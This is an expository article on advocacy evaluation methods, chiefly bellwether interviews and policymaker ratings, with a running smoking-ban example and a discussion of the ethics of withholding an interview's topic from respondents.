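# Bellwether interviews and structured expert panels in advocacy evaluation

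## What the methods are and what they are meant to detect

Advocacy evaluation systematically assesses efforts to change public policy, including any progress before a policy changes. Foundations and campaign groups commission it to learn whether their work is making a difference, often while the outcome is still undecided. Four of its techniques rely on the judgement of informed people. In bellwether interviews, an evaluator interviews influential people whose positions require them to track many policy issues ("bellwethers") and notes whether the campaign's issue comes up. In policymaker ratings, people who know a legislature well score each member's support for an issue and influence over it, and state how confident they are in those scores. An intense-period debrief is a structured interview with advocates, individually or as a group, soon after a burst of political activity. In a Delphi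 panel, experts answer questions anonymously in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

Evaluators use these techniques because the public record of what a legislature did arrives late and leaves out a lot.

### What counts of bills and votes leave out

The usual way to measure political support is to count the bills on an issue, the legislators who co-sponsor them, and the votes for and against. In *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation*, a brief for practitioners, Coffman and Reed trace the invention of policymaker ratings to dissatisfaction with these counts. The counts can mislead, because a legislator may co-sponsor a doomed bill as an easy favour to a constituency group. They also miss useful work that a legislator does in a budget negotiation or a private conversation with a committee chair. If nobody has introduced a bill yet, every count is zero, even when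 the campaign is going well.

Timing makes this worse, because foundations typically fund in increments of one to three years and changing a policy tends to take longer. Guthrie, Louie and colleagues (2005), in *The Challenge of Assessing Policy and Advocacy Activities*, therefore reject "Did policy change?" as a yardstick for most one-year grants. They also note that advocates sometimes succeed by preventing a change, and that a campaign can do everything within its control right and still lose because the legislature changes hands or economic conditions change.

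Advocates can count their own activity instead, but the number of meetings held or fact sheets mailed reveals little about whether anyone was persuaded. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen (2012), in *Advocacy Evaluation*, call such counts necessary but not sufficient. The number of emails a campaign's supporters sent, for example, may reveal very little. In a 2007 article, Julia Coffman cited an estimate that the US Congress received 200 million constituent messages a year, or almost 375,000 per member, and that some offices had set up barriers to keep them out.

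In *Refining advocacy assessment*, Buffardi, Hearn and Tilley (2017) describe many of the available measures as either too narrow and short-term, like media citations, or too distant, like a change in legislation. In one case they had worked on, a media search for the campaign's name would have understated the role of an institution that was widely seen as one of the main contributors to the change but worked mostly behind the scenes.

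Evaluators filled the gap with interim outcomes, which are changes that advocates expect on the way to a policy change, such as more attention from legislators. Coffman's example is the Million Mom March of May 2000, when as many as 750,000 people marched in Washington against weak gun laws. Gun policy did not change, at least not right away. But a national network of 75 chapters formed afterwards to press for state and federal gun laws, and evaluators who looked only at legislation would have missed it.

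Evaluators who use interim outcomes can pick whichever ones are easy to find. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen want them to ask "so what?" about every proposed measure. In 2012 they still listed as open questions whether cultivating champions in a legislature is worthwhile and whether an organisation's capacity for advocacy predicts later wins. Attention from decision makers is easier to justify as a measure than most interim outcomes, since an issue that no legislator is considering is unlikely to become law. But Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats reaching the agenda and adopting a policy as separate phases, and in the second phase an idea still has to beat its competitors.

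### Agenda, salience, framing and political will

The **policy agenda** is the short list of issues that decision makers are giving serious attention to at a given time. For example, a proposal to ban smoking in a state's restaurants may concern an issue that is not on the state's agenda, even if smoking harms thousands of residents. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), summarising research on agenda setting, note that problems do not attract attention simply because people think they are important.

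**Salience** is an issue's rank among those competing for decision makers' attention. Restaurant smoking, for example, might rise from twentieth place to eighth. If legislators are seriously attending to only five issues, it has gained salience without reaching the agenda. An evaluator who records only whether an issue is on the agenda will miss this change.

**Framing** is how people describe a problem, its causes and what should be done about it. Cairney and Zahariadis list several framings of tobacco from the last five decades: a popular product that brings jobs, trade and tax revenue; a harmful but legal product that people are free to use; a harm to the public that governments should regulate; and part of an "epidemic". Under the "free to use" framing, smoking in a restaurant is the diner's own business, while under the "harm to the public" framing it is a danger to the waiter, so the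 obvious remedy is different.

Salience and framing can change independently. Legislators might discuss restaurant smoking more than ever, but as a question of whether a ban would bankrupt small businesses. The issue's salience would have risen, yet the campaign might have been better off if legislators had not discussed it at all.

*Evaluating advocacy* (Naeve, Fischer-Mackey and colleagues, 2017) defines **political will** as the willingness of policymakers to act in support of an issue or proposal. It does not follow from salience or framing. A legislator can rank restaurant smoking near the top of the agenda, accept that it endangers waiters, and still vote against a ban because restaurant owners at home oppose it. Bellwether interviews mostly provide evidence about salience and framing. Policymaker ratings come closer to measuring political will, and they include influence because a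 committee chair's willingness usually counts for more than a newcomer's.

### Level, shift and contribution

Evaluations often fail to distinguish three questions about an issue: where it stands now (**level**), whether that has changed since some earlier point (**shift**), and what part the advocacy effort played in a change that had several causes (**contribution**).

In an invented example, an evaluator asks 40 well-placed people in the state to name the three issues at the top of the policy agenda, and 6 of them name restaurant smoking, a level of 15 percent. Two years later the evaluator runs a second wave (round of data collection), and 14 of 40 name it, a level of 35 percent. The apparent shift is 20 percentage points, though chance or a change in who agreed to talk might account for some of that. Between the two waves, the campaign ran its advertisements, a neighbouring state passed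 its own ban, and a well-known local chef died of lung cancer. The interviews are evidence of a shift, but the evaluator cannot use them to work out how much each cause contributed.

One wave of interviews therefore cannot show that an issue has "risen", although a report based on one wave can easily give that impression. The field's vocabulary adds to the confusion. Naeve and colleagues' list of interim outcomes describes salience as an *increase* in the importance that an audience assigns to an issue, whereas the word otherwise refers to the level of importance.

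Contribution is by far the hardest of the three to establish. Guthrie and colleagues point out that policy advocacy has no control group, because nobody can rerun the legislative session without the campaign. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen advise evaluators to look for meaningful evidence of a contribution instead of trying to attribute a change to one actor. Their reasoning is partly political, since if one member of a coalition gets the credit for a win, every member will claim it and the coalition will suffer.

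A serious claim that a campaign contributed to an outcome requires looking for rival explanations and testing them. Naeve and colleagues describe how the evaluator Michael Quinn Patton did this for a nine-month campaign, funded with more than $2 million, to influence a US Supreme Court decision. Patton interviewed 45 people directly involved in the campaign or the case, reviewed more than 30 court documents and 20 scholarly works, and eliminated other explanations before concluding that the campaign had contributed significantly. Even after this work, the conclusion was still a judgement about plausibility. Stronger designs are rare. Naeve and colleagues analysed 56 impact evaluations of advocacy and found no theory-based evaluations of policy advocacy, meaning studies that test each link in the expected chain of causes.

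The four methods were not all designed to answer the same question. The Harvard Family Research Project, a research group then at Harvard's Graduate School of Education, designed bellwether interviews to establish a level. Its *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda* gives the aims as finding where an issue sits in the "policy agenda queue", how influential people think and talk about it, and how likely they are to act. Repeating the interviews gives evidence of a shift. The design has one safeguard on contribution, that at least half the respondents should be unconnected bellwethers, who have no special tie to the issue. Coffman and Reed argue that if these respondents know about the issue, advocacy is a more likely source than personal experience. That seems right, but it does not rule out the neighbouring state's ban as an alternative explanation.

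Policymaker ratings also measure a level, and evaluators can repeat them every year to look for a shift, but they don't show why a score went up. Debriefs come closest to showing contribution, because advocates recount what they did and how decision makers responded, including in private. But the advocates have a stake in the account they give. Buffardi and colleagues observe that both parties to a private conversation may have reasons to overstate or understate its influence, so an evaluator cannot be sure in which direction to correct their accounts.

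Delphi panels were designed for forecasting rather than for answering any of the three questions, but an evaluator can put any of them to a panel and get a pooled opinion about the answer.

### Where the methods came from

Buffardi and colleagues trace the first attempts to monitor and evaluate advocacy to the mid-1990s. Guthrie and colleagues interviewed 20 evaluation experts for a 2005 report to The California Endowment, a health foundation, and found that advocacy evaluation still had no widely used method and was not a real field.

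The first three methods date from about this time. The Harvard Family Research Project developed bellwether interviews for its evaluation of a California preschool programme and conducted the first set in 2005. It also devised policymaker ratings. Innovation Network, an evaluation organisation in Washington, developed the intense-period debrief in spring 2006 while evaluating an immigration reform coalition whose leaders were too busy for ordinary interviews. The Evaluation Exchange's *Advocacy and Policy Change* (2007), a special issue of the Harvard group's periodical, presented the bellwether method and the debrief. The American Evaluation Association launched an interest group on the subject that year, and it had nearly 800 members by 2012.

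Coffman and Reed's brief, which Naeve and colleagues date to 2009, then presented the three methods together, along with a technique for mapping systems. They describe the methods as relevant, timely and undemanding of advocates' time, and say that evaluators had tested all of them in real evaluations. Coffman had worked with the Harvard Family Research Project since 1996 and Reed was on the staff of Innovation Network, so the brief is the developers' account of their tools. It explains how to use the methods and gives examples, but it does not check the results against what policymakers later did.

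Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with roots in military work, developed the Delphi panel in the 1950s to pool experts' forecasts. Evaluators later borrowed the method, whose design is not specific to politics.

### Kingdon's interviews in Washington

Political scientists used interviews to measure agendas well before advocacy evaluators did. In *Advocacy and Policy Change Evaluation*, Gardner and Brindis complain that evaluators know too little of the political science on subjects such as agenda setting. The work of John Kingdon of the University of Michigan is a good reason to take that complaint seriously. His 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, examines how issues become issues in the first place.

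*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies, 1976, 1977, 1978, 1979* (Kingdon, 2011), the archived record of the study, describes 247 interviews conducted in four waves, one each summer from 1976 to 1979. Many respondents took part more than once, so there were fewer respondents than interviews. They worked on health or transportation policy in Congress and the executive branch, or around the federal government as lobbyists, journalists, academics and consultants. Kingdon did not select them at random. The interviewer could reorder or skip questions, but the central ones kept roughly the same wording. Kingdon believed that a microphone made such people less candid, so he took notes instead of recording and wrote them up immediately afterwards.

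Evaluators can learn most from Kingdon's coding. Two coders read each write-up and judged how prominent each problem was (very, somewhat or little) and whether the respondent had raised it spontaneously or in answer to a question. A code for "never mentioned" brought the total to seven categories. For nearly all of the analysis, Kingdon merged these into two. A problem counted as prominent only if the respondent had raised it unprompted and treated it as very or somewhat prominent. A respondent who spoke at length about a problem, but only after Kingdon asked, went into the same category as one who never mentioned it. This strict rule guards against the interviewer creating the salience that the interview is supposed to measure.

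Four waves of interviews let Kingdon report both how often respondents mentioned an issue and how that changed, for instance that they mentioned it frequently in 1978 but not in 1979. Some of the difference between those two years could come from changes in who was interviewed and how. The first two waves were all face to face. In 1978 Kingdon telephoned earlier respondents and met only the new ones in person, and in 1979 he added no new respondents and did every interview by telephone.

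Kingdon's study also had a narrower scope than bellwether interviews. His respondents were specialists, so the study shows which problems stood high *within* health or transportation. Bellwether interviews are meant to show where an issue stands among all others, so they need people from outside the field. Kingdon was also not evaluating a campaign, so he did not ask about one group's contribution in the way a funder would.

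### The four methods compared

The table follows Coffman and Reed on the uses of the first three methods. For the weaknesses of ratings and debriefs, it draws on Naeve and colleagues, who say that ratings can mislead and leave out context and that debriefs are vulnerable to respondent bias.

| Method | Who supplies the judgement | Kind of data | When to use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
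| Bellwether interviews | Influential people who track many issues, at least half of them with no special tie to this one | Mostly qualitative, plus counts of unprompted mentions | To find out whether an issue is on the agenda, how people talk about it and whether they expect action | A small, hand-picked sample, with little evidence about what caused a shift |
| Policymaker ratings | Advocates or other informed observers, at least three to five of them | Numerical scores for support, influence and confidence | To follow support among a defined group of policymakers over time | Scores can mislead, and they leave out the political context |
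| Intense-period debrief | Advocates who took part in the events | Qualitative accounts | Soon after a burst of activity that left no time for data collection | Respondents have a stake in how the story comes out |
| Delphi panel | Experts who answer anonymously | Ratings or estimates over several rounds, often with written reasons | When direct evidence is missing and informed opinion is scattered | Experts can converge on a wrong answer |

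## Running bellwether interviews

Bellwether interviews differ from ordinary interviews with informed sources in two ways. At least half the sample should be bellwethers with no connection to the issue, and no respondent learns beforehand which issue the evaluator is studying. Coffman and Reed divide the work into five steps: choose the categories of people, select individuals, set up the interviews, conduct them, and analyse the answers. The two distinctive features belong to selection and set-up, so mistakes in those steps can spoil the results before any interview takes place.

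Take again the invented campaign to ban smoking in a state's restaurants, whose evaluator plans to interview 40 people.

### Choosing the categories

Coffman and Reed suggest interviewing policymakers, the media, funders, researchers and think tanks, business, trade associations and advocates. The evaluator should pick the categories whose opinions matter on the issue. For example, an evaluator would need to interview people who follow business regulation about a smoking ban, but probably not about a change to court procedure.

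Legislators and senior officials are closest to the decision, but they are hard to book and skilled at telling visitors what they want to hear. Political journalists have to follow the whole legislature, though they may confuse what is on the agenda with what makes a good story. Business lobbyists watch for anything that might cost their members money, so they may notice a proposal early. Academics have more time to talk but are sometimes far from the politics.

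Advocates will put the issue they work on near the top of the agenda, whether it is smoking or housing, so it is safer to leave their answers out of the main count of unprompted mentions. They are still worth interviewing about who supports and opposes a ban.

Dividing respondents into more categories leaves fewer people in each. With forty respondents in six categories, each category has only six or seven people, which is too few to compare legislators with journalists. An evaluator who needs that comparison should use two or three categories.

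The right number of interviews depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. In *Attributing Development Impact*, Copestake, Morsink and Remnant (2019) discuss sample size for the Qualitative Impact Protocol (QuIP), a method of interviewing the intended beneficiaries of development projects. They cite a study in which the first 12 interviews yielded 92 percent of the 114 themes identified. A dozen interviews might therefore be enough to learn how well-placed people talk about restaurant smoking. But 12 is too few to measure what share of those people have it in mind, because each respondent accounts for about eight percentage points, compared with two and a half in a sample of 40.

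### Selecting individuals

Coffman and Reed advise evaluators to write selection criteria first and then ask experts in the subject to nominate people who meet them. Besides the rule about unconnected bellwethers, the criteria might include a balance of political parties, regions, genders and ethnic groups.

Including unconnected bellwethers keeps an evaluator from mistaking professional familiarity for the effect of a campaign. The chair of the health committee would know about restaurant smoking even without a campaign, but the chair of the transport committee might not. Coffman and Reed don't explain why they set the threshold at one half. A sample of only unconnected people would measure salience more accurately, but it would exclude the respondents who can explain the politics of a ban in detail. A mixed sample is therefore a reasonable compromise.

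The rule can fail in several ways. Some ties are invisible from outside, as when the transport chair's brother owns a restaurant. Experts in tobacco policy tend to nominate people they have met, many of them through tobacco policy. A successful campaign will also recruit influential supporters, so someone with no connection in the first wave of interviews may have one by the second.

An evaluator can reduce these problems by choosing the unconnected half from a list of positions, such as the chairs of committees that don't deal with health and the political editors of the largest newspapers. The evaluator can also ask respondents about any ties to the issue at the end of the interview, and reclassify them if necessary. It also helps to report the two halves separately. If only the connected half mentions smoking more often than before, the campaign may have energised its own field without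 reaching anyone else.

Evaluators often have to interview whichever bellwethers are available. Joelle Cook of Organizational Research Services (ORS), an evaluation firm in Seattle, describes using the method in two studies. One was a before-and-after evaluation of a campaign to promote library funding to the public and, through the public, to local decision makers. The other was a forward-looking evaluation of advocacy for education reform. The evaluators worked closely with their clients to list bellwethers, but they had to rely partly on convenience sampling (interviewing whoever on the list was available) because bellwethers had limited time and some public officials had left office.

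This matters more for the library study, because a before-and-after comparison depends on the two groups being alike. Officials who find time to talk may be more interested in policy than their peers, or less involved in major decisions. To handle turnover, the evaluator can sample offices instead of individuals, so that the new chair of the budget committee replaces the old one. For refusals, the evaluator can keep a reserve list within each category and record who declined.

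Cook's team involved the client in drawing up the list, which helps because a campaign usually knows far better than an outside evaluator who matters in its state. But the campaign may also favour people it gets on with, and it may mention the forthcoming interviews to them. A sensible arrangement is for the client to suggest many more names than the evaluator needs, and for the evaluator to choose among them without telling the client which ones.

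### Withholding the topic

Coffman and Reed want evaluators who are setting up interviews to tell respondents in general terms what the conversation will cover, without revealing the specific issue. A legislator who knows that the interview is about restaurant smoking will think about smoking on the way there or ask an aide for a briefing note. When the interviewer then asks about the top issues in the state, smoking will already be on the legislator's mind, and mentioning it may seem polite.

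The description respondents receive before the interview should be general enough not to suggest which issues to name. Elizabeth Blair, who described the method for the Harvard Family Research Project in 2007, reports that respondents in the project's study of California preschool policy knew that the interview would focus on education policy for children in the state. The interviewers tried to counteract this by asking first about policy issues in general, "not just issues related to children". This probably helped, but it could not undo the hint, because someone who has spent a week expecting to discuss children's education is more likely to name education as a top issue than someone expecting to discuss state politics.

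The hint has less effect on a count of people who named preschool specifically, since education policy for children also covers school budgets, testing and teachers' pay. It should also have less effect on a comparison over time, if the evaluators describe the interview the same way in both waves. The counts in both waves might then be too high while the difference between them remains roughly right.

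Cook's team used a vaguer description, telling people that the interview would discuss a range of policy issues. This reveals less about the topic, but busy people like to know why they should give up half an hour, and some will decline a vague request. For the smoking study, "state policy issues" would be a good description and "public health policy" a tolerable one. "Tobacco policy" would prompt people to mention tobacco, so the evaluator could no longer count any mention as unprompted.

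Even with a good description, respondents may find out the topic in other ways:

- **The interviewer.** A respondent may look up the evaluator's name and find the campaign on a list of clients.
- **The client.** A personal introduction from the campaign's director will open doors, but it tells the respondent who wants to know.
- **The paperwork.** The name of the campaign can appear in an email signature, a calendar entry or a consent form.
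- **Other respondents.** Forty influential people in one state capital are likely to know each other, which is a reason to complete the interviews within a few weeks.
- **An earlier wave.** Anyone whom the evaluator interviewed two years ago may remember what most of the questions were about.

Interviewing the same people twice removes differences caused by changes in the sample, but the second interview is no longer a surprise. Recruiting new people preserves the surprise but means comparing two different groups. An evaluator with enough money could interview some of each and see whether the returning respondents mention the issue more often than the new ones.

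An invitation for the smoking study might read as follows:

> We are interviewing about 40 people who follow state policy closely, to learn which issues are getting attention and how people see them. The conversation takes 30 minutes. We are not sending detailed questions, because we want to hear your own priorities first. At the end we will tell you who commissioned the work and why, and you can withdraw any or all of your answers.

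The interviewer can also end by asking respondents what they had expected the interview to be about. This takes a few seconds and is the only direct check on whether the concealment worked. If eight of the 40 had guessed smoking, the evaluator can count unprompted mentions with and without those eight.

### A script that narrows

The interviewer starts with the broadest question and names the issue as late as possible, because anything the respondent says about it after that is prompted. The script below adapts questions from Blair and from Coffman and Reed to the smoking example. The column on what each answer is evidence of goes further than either source.

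| Question | What the answer is evidence of | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which three issues are at the top of the state's policy agenda right now? | Salience among all issues, if the respondent names smoking unprompted | A hint in the invitation, or this morning's news |
| Which three are at the top within public health? | Salience within the field, including gains too small to appear in the first answer | The interviewer has narrowed the choice, so these mentions belong in a separate count |
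| How familiar are you with proposals to ban smoking in restaurants? What have you heard? | Awareness, and the framing that the respondent uses without help | People overstate what they know, so the account matters more than the claim to be familiar |
| Who are the main advocates of a ban, and who are its main opponents? | How visible the campaign and its opponents are | Visible groups may have little influence, and influential ones may work in private |
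| Should the state adopt a ban now or in the near future? | The respondent's own position, with reasons that reveal more about framing | Politeness towards an interviewer who now seems interested in a ban |
| How likely is the state to adopt a ban within five years? | How much momentum the respondent thinks the proposal has | It is a forecast, and an informed person can be wrong |
| If the state adopts a ban, what should it worry about in carrying it out? | Practical objections, and how seriously the respondent has considered the proposal | Asking about problems tends to produce some |
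| Which messages or events on this subject do you remember? | Which parts of the campaign reached the respondent | People forget where they heard something |

The interviewer opens by asking what *is* at the top of the agenda, because asking what *should* be there would measure the respondent's preferences. A legislator who detests a smoking ban can still report that it is a top issue in the capitol. The interviewer asks for the respondent's own view later, with the question about whether the state should adopt the ban.

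Many people will answer the opening question with something as broad as "health" or "the budget". The interviewer then needs to ask what they mean by each of their three answers. Asking for details only when someone says "health" gives smoking extra chances to come up, which would inflate the count even if the interviewer never said the word.

The narrower question about public health comes from the preschool study, in which Blair's sample questions include one on the top three issues for the state's children. Interviewers who ask only a very broad question can miss modest changes. Copestake and colleagues describe this problem in a QuIP pilot in Frome, an English town whose council wanted to learn about the effects of its work on parks and other green spaces. The first trial interviews asked open questions about fitness, stress and connections with other people. Respondents rarely mentioned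 green spaces, and they credited improvements in their fitness to things like gym membership. The researcher rewrote the questionnaire twice and eventually asked directly about the use of green spaces. The answers were useful, but they addressed a different question from the original one.

If few bellwethers mentioned the issue in answer to the broadest question, that would be a legitimate finding, because most issues are not among a state's top three. The question about public health might show the evaluator that an issue has risen without reaching the top three, such as from twentieth place to eighth.

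The two published sets of sample questions differ in their order. Coffman and Reed ask about advocates and opponents before asking how likely adoption is, while Blair asks for the forecast first. Thinking about a powerful opponent might lower someone's estimate of the likelihood of adoption, and thinking about a large coalition might raise it. Neither order is obviously better, but if an evaluator changes the order between waves, that change could also explain any difference in the forecasts.

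Some evaluators may also want to ask about one or two comparison issues, which the campaign has not worked on, in as much detail as they ask about smoking. This makes it harder for interviewees to guess the client's interest, and it shows whether attention to public health rose generally. However, an evaluator cannot cover three issues in this much detail in half an hour without dropping several questions.

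### Analysing and using the answers

To analyze the interviews, the evaluator first separates what respondents said before the interviewer named the issue from what they said afterwards. The evaluator then counts unprompted mentions and codes the transcripts for framing. The coding rules need to be the same in every wave of interviews.

Coffman and Reed describe two uses for the same interviews. The summative use is to judge how far the campaign has got its messages across and moved its issue up the agenda, and the formative use is to find out what it should do differently. Suppose 30 of the 40 respondents know about the proposed smoking ban, but 20 of those 30 believe it would also cover private homes. The campaign has made people aware of the ban but needs to correct a misunderstanding about it. If most respondents name the state budget as the top issue, the campaign may do better to talk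 about the cost of treating lung disease.

In the preschool study, the Harvard evaluators looked at which messages and advocacy approaches made the most lasting impression on bellwethers. They also summarised how likely respondents thought political movement was, and used the results to start discussions about changing strategy partway through.

Clients will not always learn something new. Parker's teaching case about the same evaluation, *Evaluation of the David and Lucile Packard Foundation's Preschool for California's Children*, lists as one of the evaluation's difficulties how to get information that does more than confirm what programme officers already know. Bellwether interviews are particularly prone to this problem because a good campaign talks to influential people all the time. The answers of unconnected bellwethers are probably the most useful to the campaign, because it meets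 them least often.

A report can reveal who said what even if it leaves out names. In a group of 40 public figures, "a Republican committee chair from the north of the state" may describe only one person. A campaign that identifies its critics could use their private remarks against them. The evaluator should give the client totals and themes, and check that any quotation could have come from several people.

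### The California preschool evaluation

The preschool study was part of the evaluation of Preschool for California's Children, a grantmaking programme of the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The programme began in 2003 and aimed to secure voluntary, good-quality preschool for all of the state's three- and four-year-olds by 2013. Alongside bellwether interviews, Harvard Family Research Project staff tracked media coverage and policy, used policymaker ratings and collected reports from grantees. The foundation funded both the programme and the evaluation.

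The evaluators interviewed 40 bellwethers in 2005. Coffman and Reed list policymakers from the governor's office, the administration, the Senate, the Assembly and other policy offices, along with leaders from business, the media, academia, think tanks, advocacy and philanthropy. None of the bellwethers received money from the Packard Foundation. The evaluators chose people who worked in different parts of the state and had different levels of knowledge about the subject, and they included policymakers from different parties.

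In 2008 the evaluators repeated the interviews with more than 70 people, including 30 they had added at the local level. Adding local respondents makes sense if advocacy is also taking place locally, but it makes a direct comparison of the overall 2005 and 2008 results unreliable. If 14 of 40 state-level respondents named preschool in both years, and 6 of the 30 local respondents named it in 2008, the overall share would fall from 35 percent to 29 percent even though the state-level share had not changed. The sound comparison is between state-level respondents in 2005 and in 2008.

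*Preschool for California's Children* (Coffman, Weiss and colleagues, 2009) summarised the evaluation's findings at the programme's midpoint. Its abstract reports that a strong community of advocates had firmly rooted preschool on the state's policy agenda, and that state and local policymakers now supported expanding good-quality preschool, where their support had previously been only nominal. These favourable conclusions rest on all of the evaluation's methods together. Neither the abstract nor Coffman and Reed's brief gives the percentage of bellwethers who named preschool in either year, so readers cannot tell how large the shift was, or whether the interviews alone would have revealed one.

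The political context also changed between the waves. In 2006 California voters rejected Proposition 82, a ballot measure on universal preschool, as the New America Foundation recounts in *On The Cusp in CA*. The statewide vote put the issue in front of every politically informed person, including unconnected bellwethers. Greater familiarity in 2008 could therefore reflect the ballot campaign, and greater pessimism could reflect the defeat.

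California eventually adopted the policy, though later than the programme hoped. According to a timeline from the Packard Foundation (2024), the Kindergarten Readiness Act first created a new grade for four-year-olds with autumn birthdays. In 2021 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill to gradually make that grade universal. By then, the five-year periods that bellwethers considered in 2005 and 2008 had both ended, so those who thought universal preschool unlikely within five years were right.

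### When the client is the topic

A bellwether study can also ask about the client's own reputation. *Who Speaks for Children*, a memo from the advocacy organisation First Focus on Children, covers interviews with leaders in US federal policymaking and advocacy. Its main finding is that these leaders see First Focus on Children as a prominent voice for children. They named a wide range of relevant organisations, but only a few consistently. They also identified many children's issues that were on Washington's agenda, and urgent ones that Washington was neglecting.

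Concealment matters even more in a study of an organisation, like this one, than in a study of an issue, because people find it easier to be frank about a policy than about an organisation whose representative may be listening. If respondents name First Focus when asked who speaks for children, that is good evidence of its prominence, unless they know who commissioned the interview and may be naming it out of politeness. The memo's summary of findings gives no counts and doesn't say whether respondents knew, so its main finding is hard to weigh. The observation that leaders consistently named only a few organisations is more informative, because a wish to flatter the client would not have produced it.

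The memo is also mostly about the organisation's standing in its field. An advocacy group can become better known while its issues lose ground, so an evaluator interested in both needs to ask about each separately.

### Consent and the withheld topic

Bellwether evaluators don't tell people what the interview is really about, so that they can't prepare for it. This raises an ethical question because the usual standard for research is informed consent, which means that people agree to take part after learning what matters to their decision. *Ethics in Social Research*, a study of research participants' own views, found that participants value a clear purpose, honesty, and knowing what to expect so that they can prepare.

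Some of the withholding in bellwether interviews is ordinary interview practice. The University of Oxford's research ethics committee suggests in its guidance that sharing questions in advance may help, but accepts that this is unnecessary or inappropriate for some types of interview. In a review of the literature on the ethics of in-depth interviews, Allmark and colleagues (2009) observe that interviewers find it hard to give full information at the outset, partly because the interviews sometimes probe unexpected areas. They conclude that informed consent is problematic for this kind of research in general.

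The bellwether case is harder to excuse, though, because the evaluator knows where the conversation will lead and has decided not to tell the interviewee. In the interviews that Allmark and colleagues discuss, the researcher may not know this in advance.

QuIP researchers have thought about this more than most because they withhold more information from respondents. Copestake and colleagues call it "ethically contentious" to be less than fully transparent about the purpose of an interview. They defend the practice mainly on the grounds that it makes the evidence more credible, so others take respondents' words more seriously and use them better. They compare it with blinding in clinical trials, and accept it only if respondents are not at risk of harm or retribution.

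That defence fits QuIP better than bellwether interviews. QuIP respondents are the people a project is meant to help, so they stand to gain if it improves. A legislator who opposes smoking bans gains nothing by helping a pro-ban campaign sharpen its message, and might reasonably have refused to take part. However, bellwethers are powerful people with long experience of interviews, and they can end one whenever they like. The most likely harm to them is political embarrassment, which confidentiality can mostly prevent.

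The comparison with clinical trials does suggest a way to make the practice more acceptable. Patients in a blinded trial agree not to be told which treatment they are getting, and bellwethers can likewise agree not to be told the specific issue. *Managing relationships in qualitative impact evaluation of international development* (Copestake, Allan and colleagues, 2018) argues that openness about the process can answer the ethical concerns. The sample invitation above is open in this way because it tells people that the evaluator is holding something back and when they will learn what it is.

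At the end of the interview, the interviewer should name the client, explain the purpose and let the respondent withdraw answers. If someone asks at the start who is paying, the interviewer may offer to explain at the end, but must not give a false answer. If the respondent insists, the interviewer should tell them and flag the interview so that the evaluator can leave it out of the count of unprompted mentions. Some officials and journalists may work under rules that require them to know the sponsor first, and the interviewer should also tell them and flag their interviews.

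The description of the interview also has to be true. Interviewers can say that the conversation will cover "a range of policy issues" if it will, but if they then spend 28 of 30 minutes on smoking, the respondent has good reason to feel deceived. Asking about comparison issues also makes the description more accurate.

### Does blinding change the answers?

QuIP offers the closest experience with this kind of concealment. Its researchers use "double blindfolding", in which neither the interviewer nor the respondent knows which project is being evaluated or who commissioned the study. They want to avoid what they call confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour the project by telling interviewers what they think the interviewers want to hear. An interviewer who doesn't know about the project also can't steer people towards it. Bellwether interviewers can't work entirely this way because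 their script names the issue halfway through, but they could work without knowing who the client is.

Blindfolding can succeed with officials as well as with villagers. Copestake and colleagues describe an evaluation of a nutrition project that the charity Save the Children ran in southern Tanzania. Researchers interviewed six government staff and four people from partner organisations, as well as the project's intended households. Some of the charity's staff doubted that anyone could hide the subject from officials who worked with the charity. Partway through, the project's manager asked the local nutrition officer, who had already been interviewed, whether anyone had been to talk about the project, and the officer said no. When the researchers revealed the purpose at a workshop, the interviewers and the partners confirmed that they hadn't known it.

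This was harder in England. Voscur, a Bristol organisation that supports voluntary groups, used QuIP to study its own effects on those groups, with seven interviews in 2017 and a sample of 24 in 2018. The groups expected a full explanation of the study's purpose, as is the professional norm in their sector, and they received one. The 2018 research team reported that openness may have helped, because people thought the research important and were happy to take part. Bellwethers in a state capital are probably more like the Bristol groups than the Tanzanian households, so an evaluator should expect some of them to ask about the purpose.

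None of this shows that blindfolding changes people's answers. Remnant (2017), one of QuIP's developers, wrote that blinding combined with open-ended questions "ensures honest feedback". The 2019 book, which Remnant co-edited, more cautiously describes the nature and extent of confirmation bias as unknown, and calls it a fallacy to assume that bias must increase whenever researchers drop the blindfold. The evaluators in the Tanzanian case showed that concealment was feasible, but they did not interview a similar group openly for comparison.

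The case for concealment is strongest for the opening question about the agenda. It hardly needs experimental evidence there, because respondents cannot mention a topic unprompted if the invitation has already named it. By the later questions, about whether the state should adopt a ban or how likely it is to do so, respondents know the topic and only the client's identity is still hidden. Hiding that might make people franker, but the evidence is thin.

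An evaluator could test this by randomly choosing which respondents learn the client's name at the start and which learn it at the end, then comparing their answers. One study of 40 people would be too small to be conclusive. If 7 of the 20 respondents told at the start supported a ban, compared with 3 of the 20 told at the end, chance alone could easily explain the gap. But evaluators who used the same procedure in several studies could pool their results, with little extra work for any of them.

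## Rating policymakers' support and influence

Bellwether interviews can show that restaurant smoking is rising on a state's agenda, but they provide much less information about which legislators support a ban and whether those legislators could get one passed. Policymaker ratings provide this information with little extra effort, because a campaign's staff learn this kind of thing in their ordinary work at the capitol.

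### The three scales

The table condenses the three scales in Coffman and Reed's brief.

| Score | Support | Influence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not at all supportive: no sign of speaking or acting for the issue, or opposes it | Not very influential: meets none or one of six criteria | Not very confident: a guess from third-hand or unreliable information |
| 2 | Somewhat supportive: has expressed a favourable view, perhaps only in private | Somewhat influential: meets at least two criteria | Somewhat confident: an informed guess, such as consistent but vague reports from several sources |
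| 3 | Supportive: occasionally does something for the issue beyond voting, in public or behind the scenes | Influential: meets three or four criteria, or sits on a key committee | Extremely confident: direct contact, or a trusted source |
| 4 | Extremely supportive: a well-known champion who regularly takes the lead | Extremely influential: meets five or six criteria, holds a formal leadership position or chairs a key committee | (The scale stops at 3) |

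The six criteria for influence are majority party membership, expertise in the subject, seniority, a reputation for exercising power, a seat on a key committee, and a formal leadership position. The scoring levels overlap. For example, a new legislator whose only qualification is a seat on the health committee could score a 1 for meeting one criterion or a 3 for holding that seat. A sensible rule is to give each policymaker the highest score they qualify for. The evaluator can look up party, committees, leadership posts and years of service in advance, so the raters need to judge only expertise and reputation.

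The support scale gives more weight to effort than to votes. A legislator who would reliably vote for a smoking ban but does nothing else for it can't score above 2. A campaign could therefore have enough votes to win even when the average support score is close to 2.

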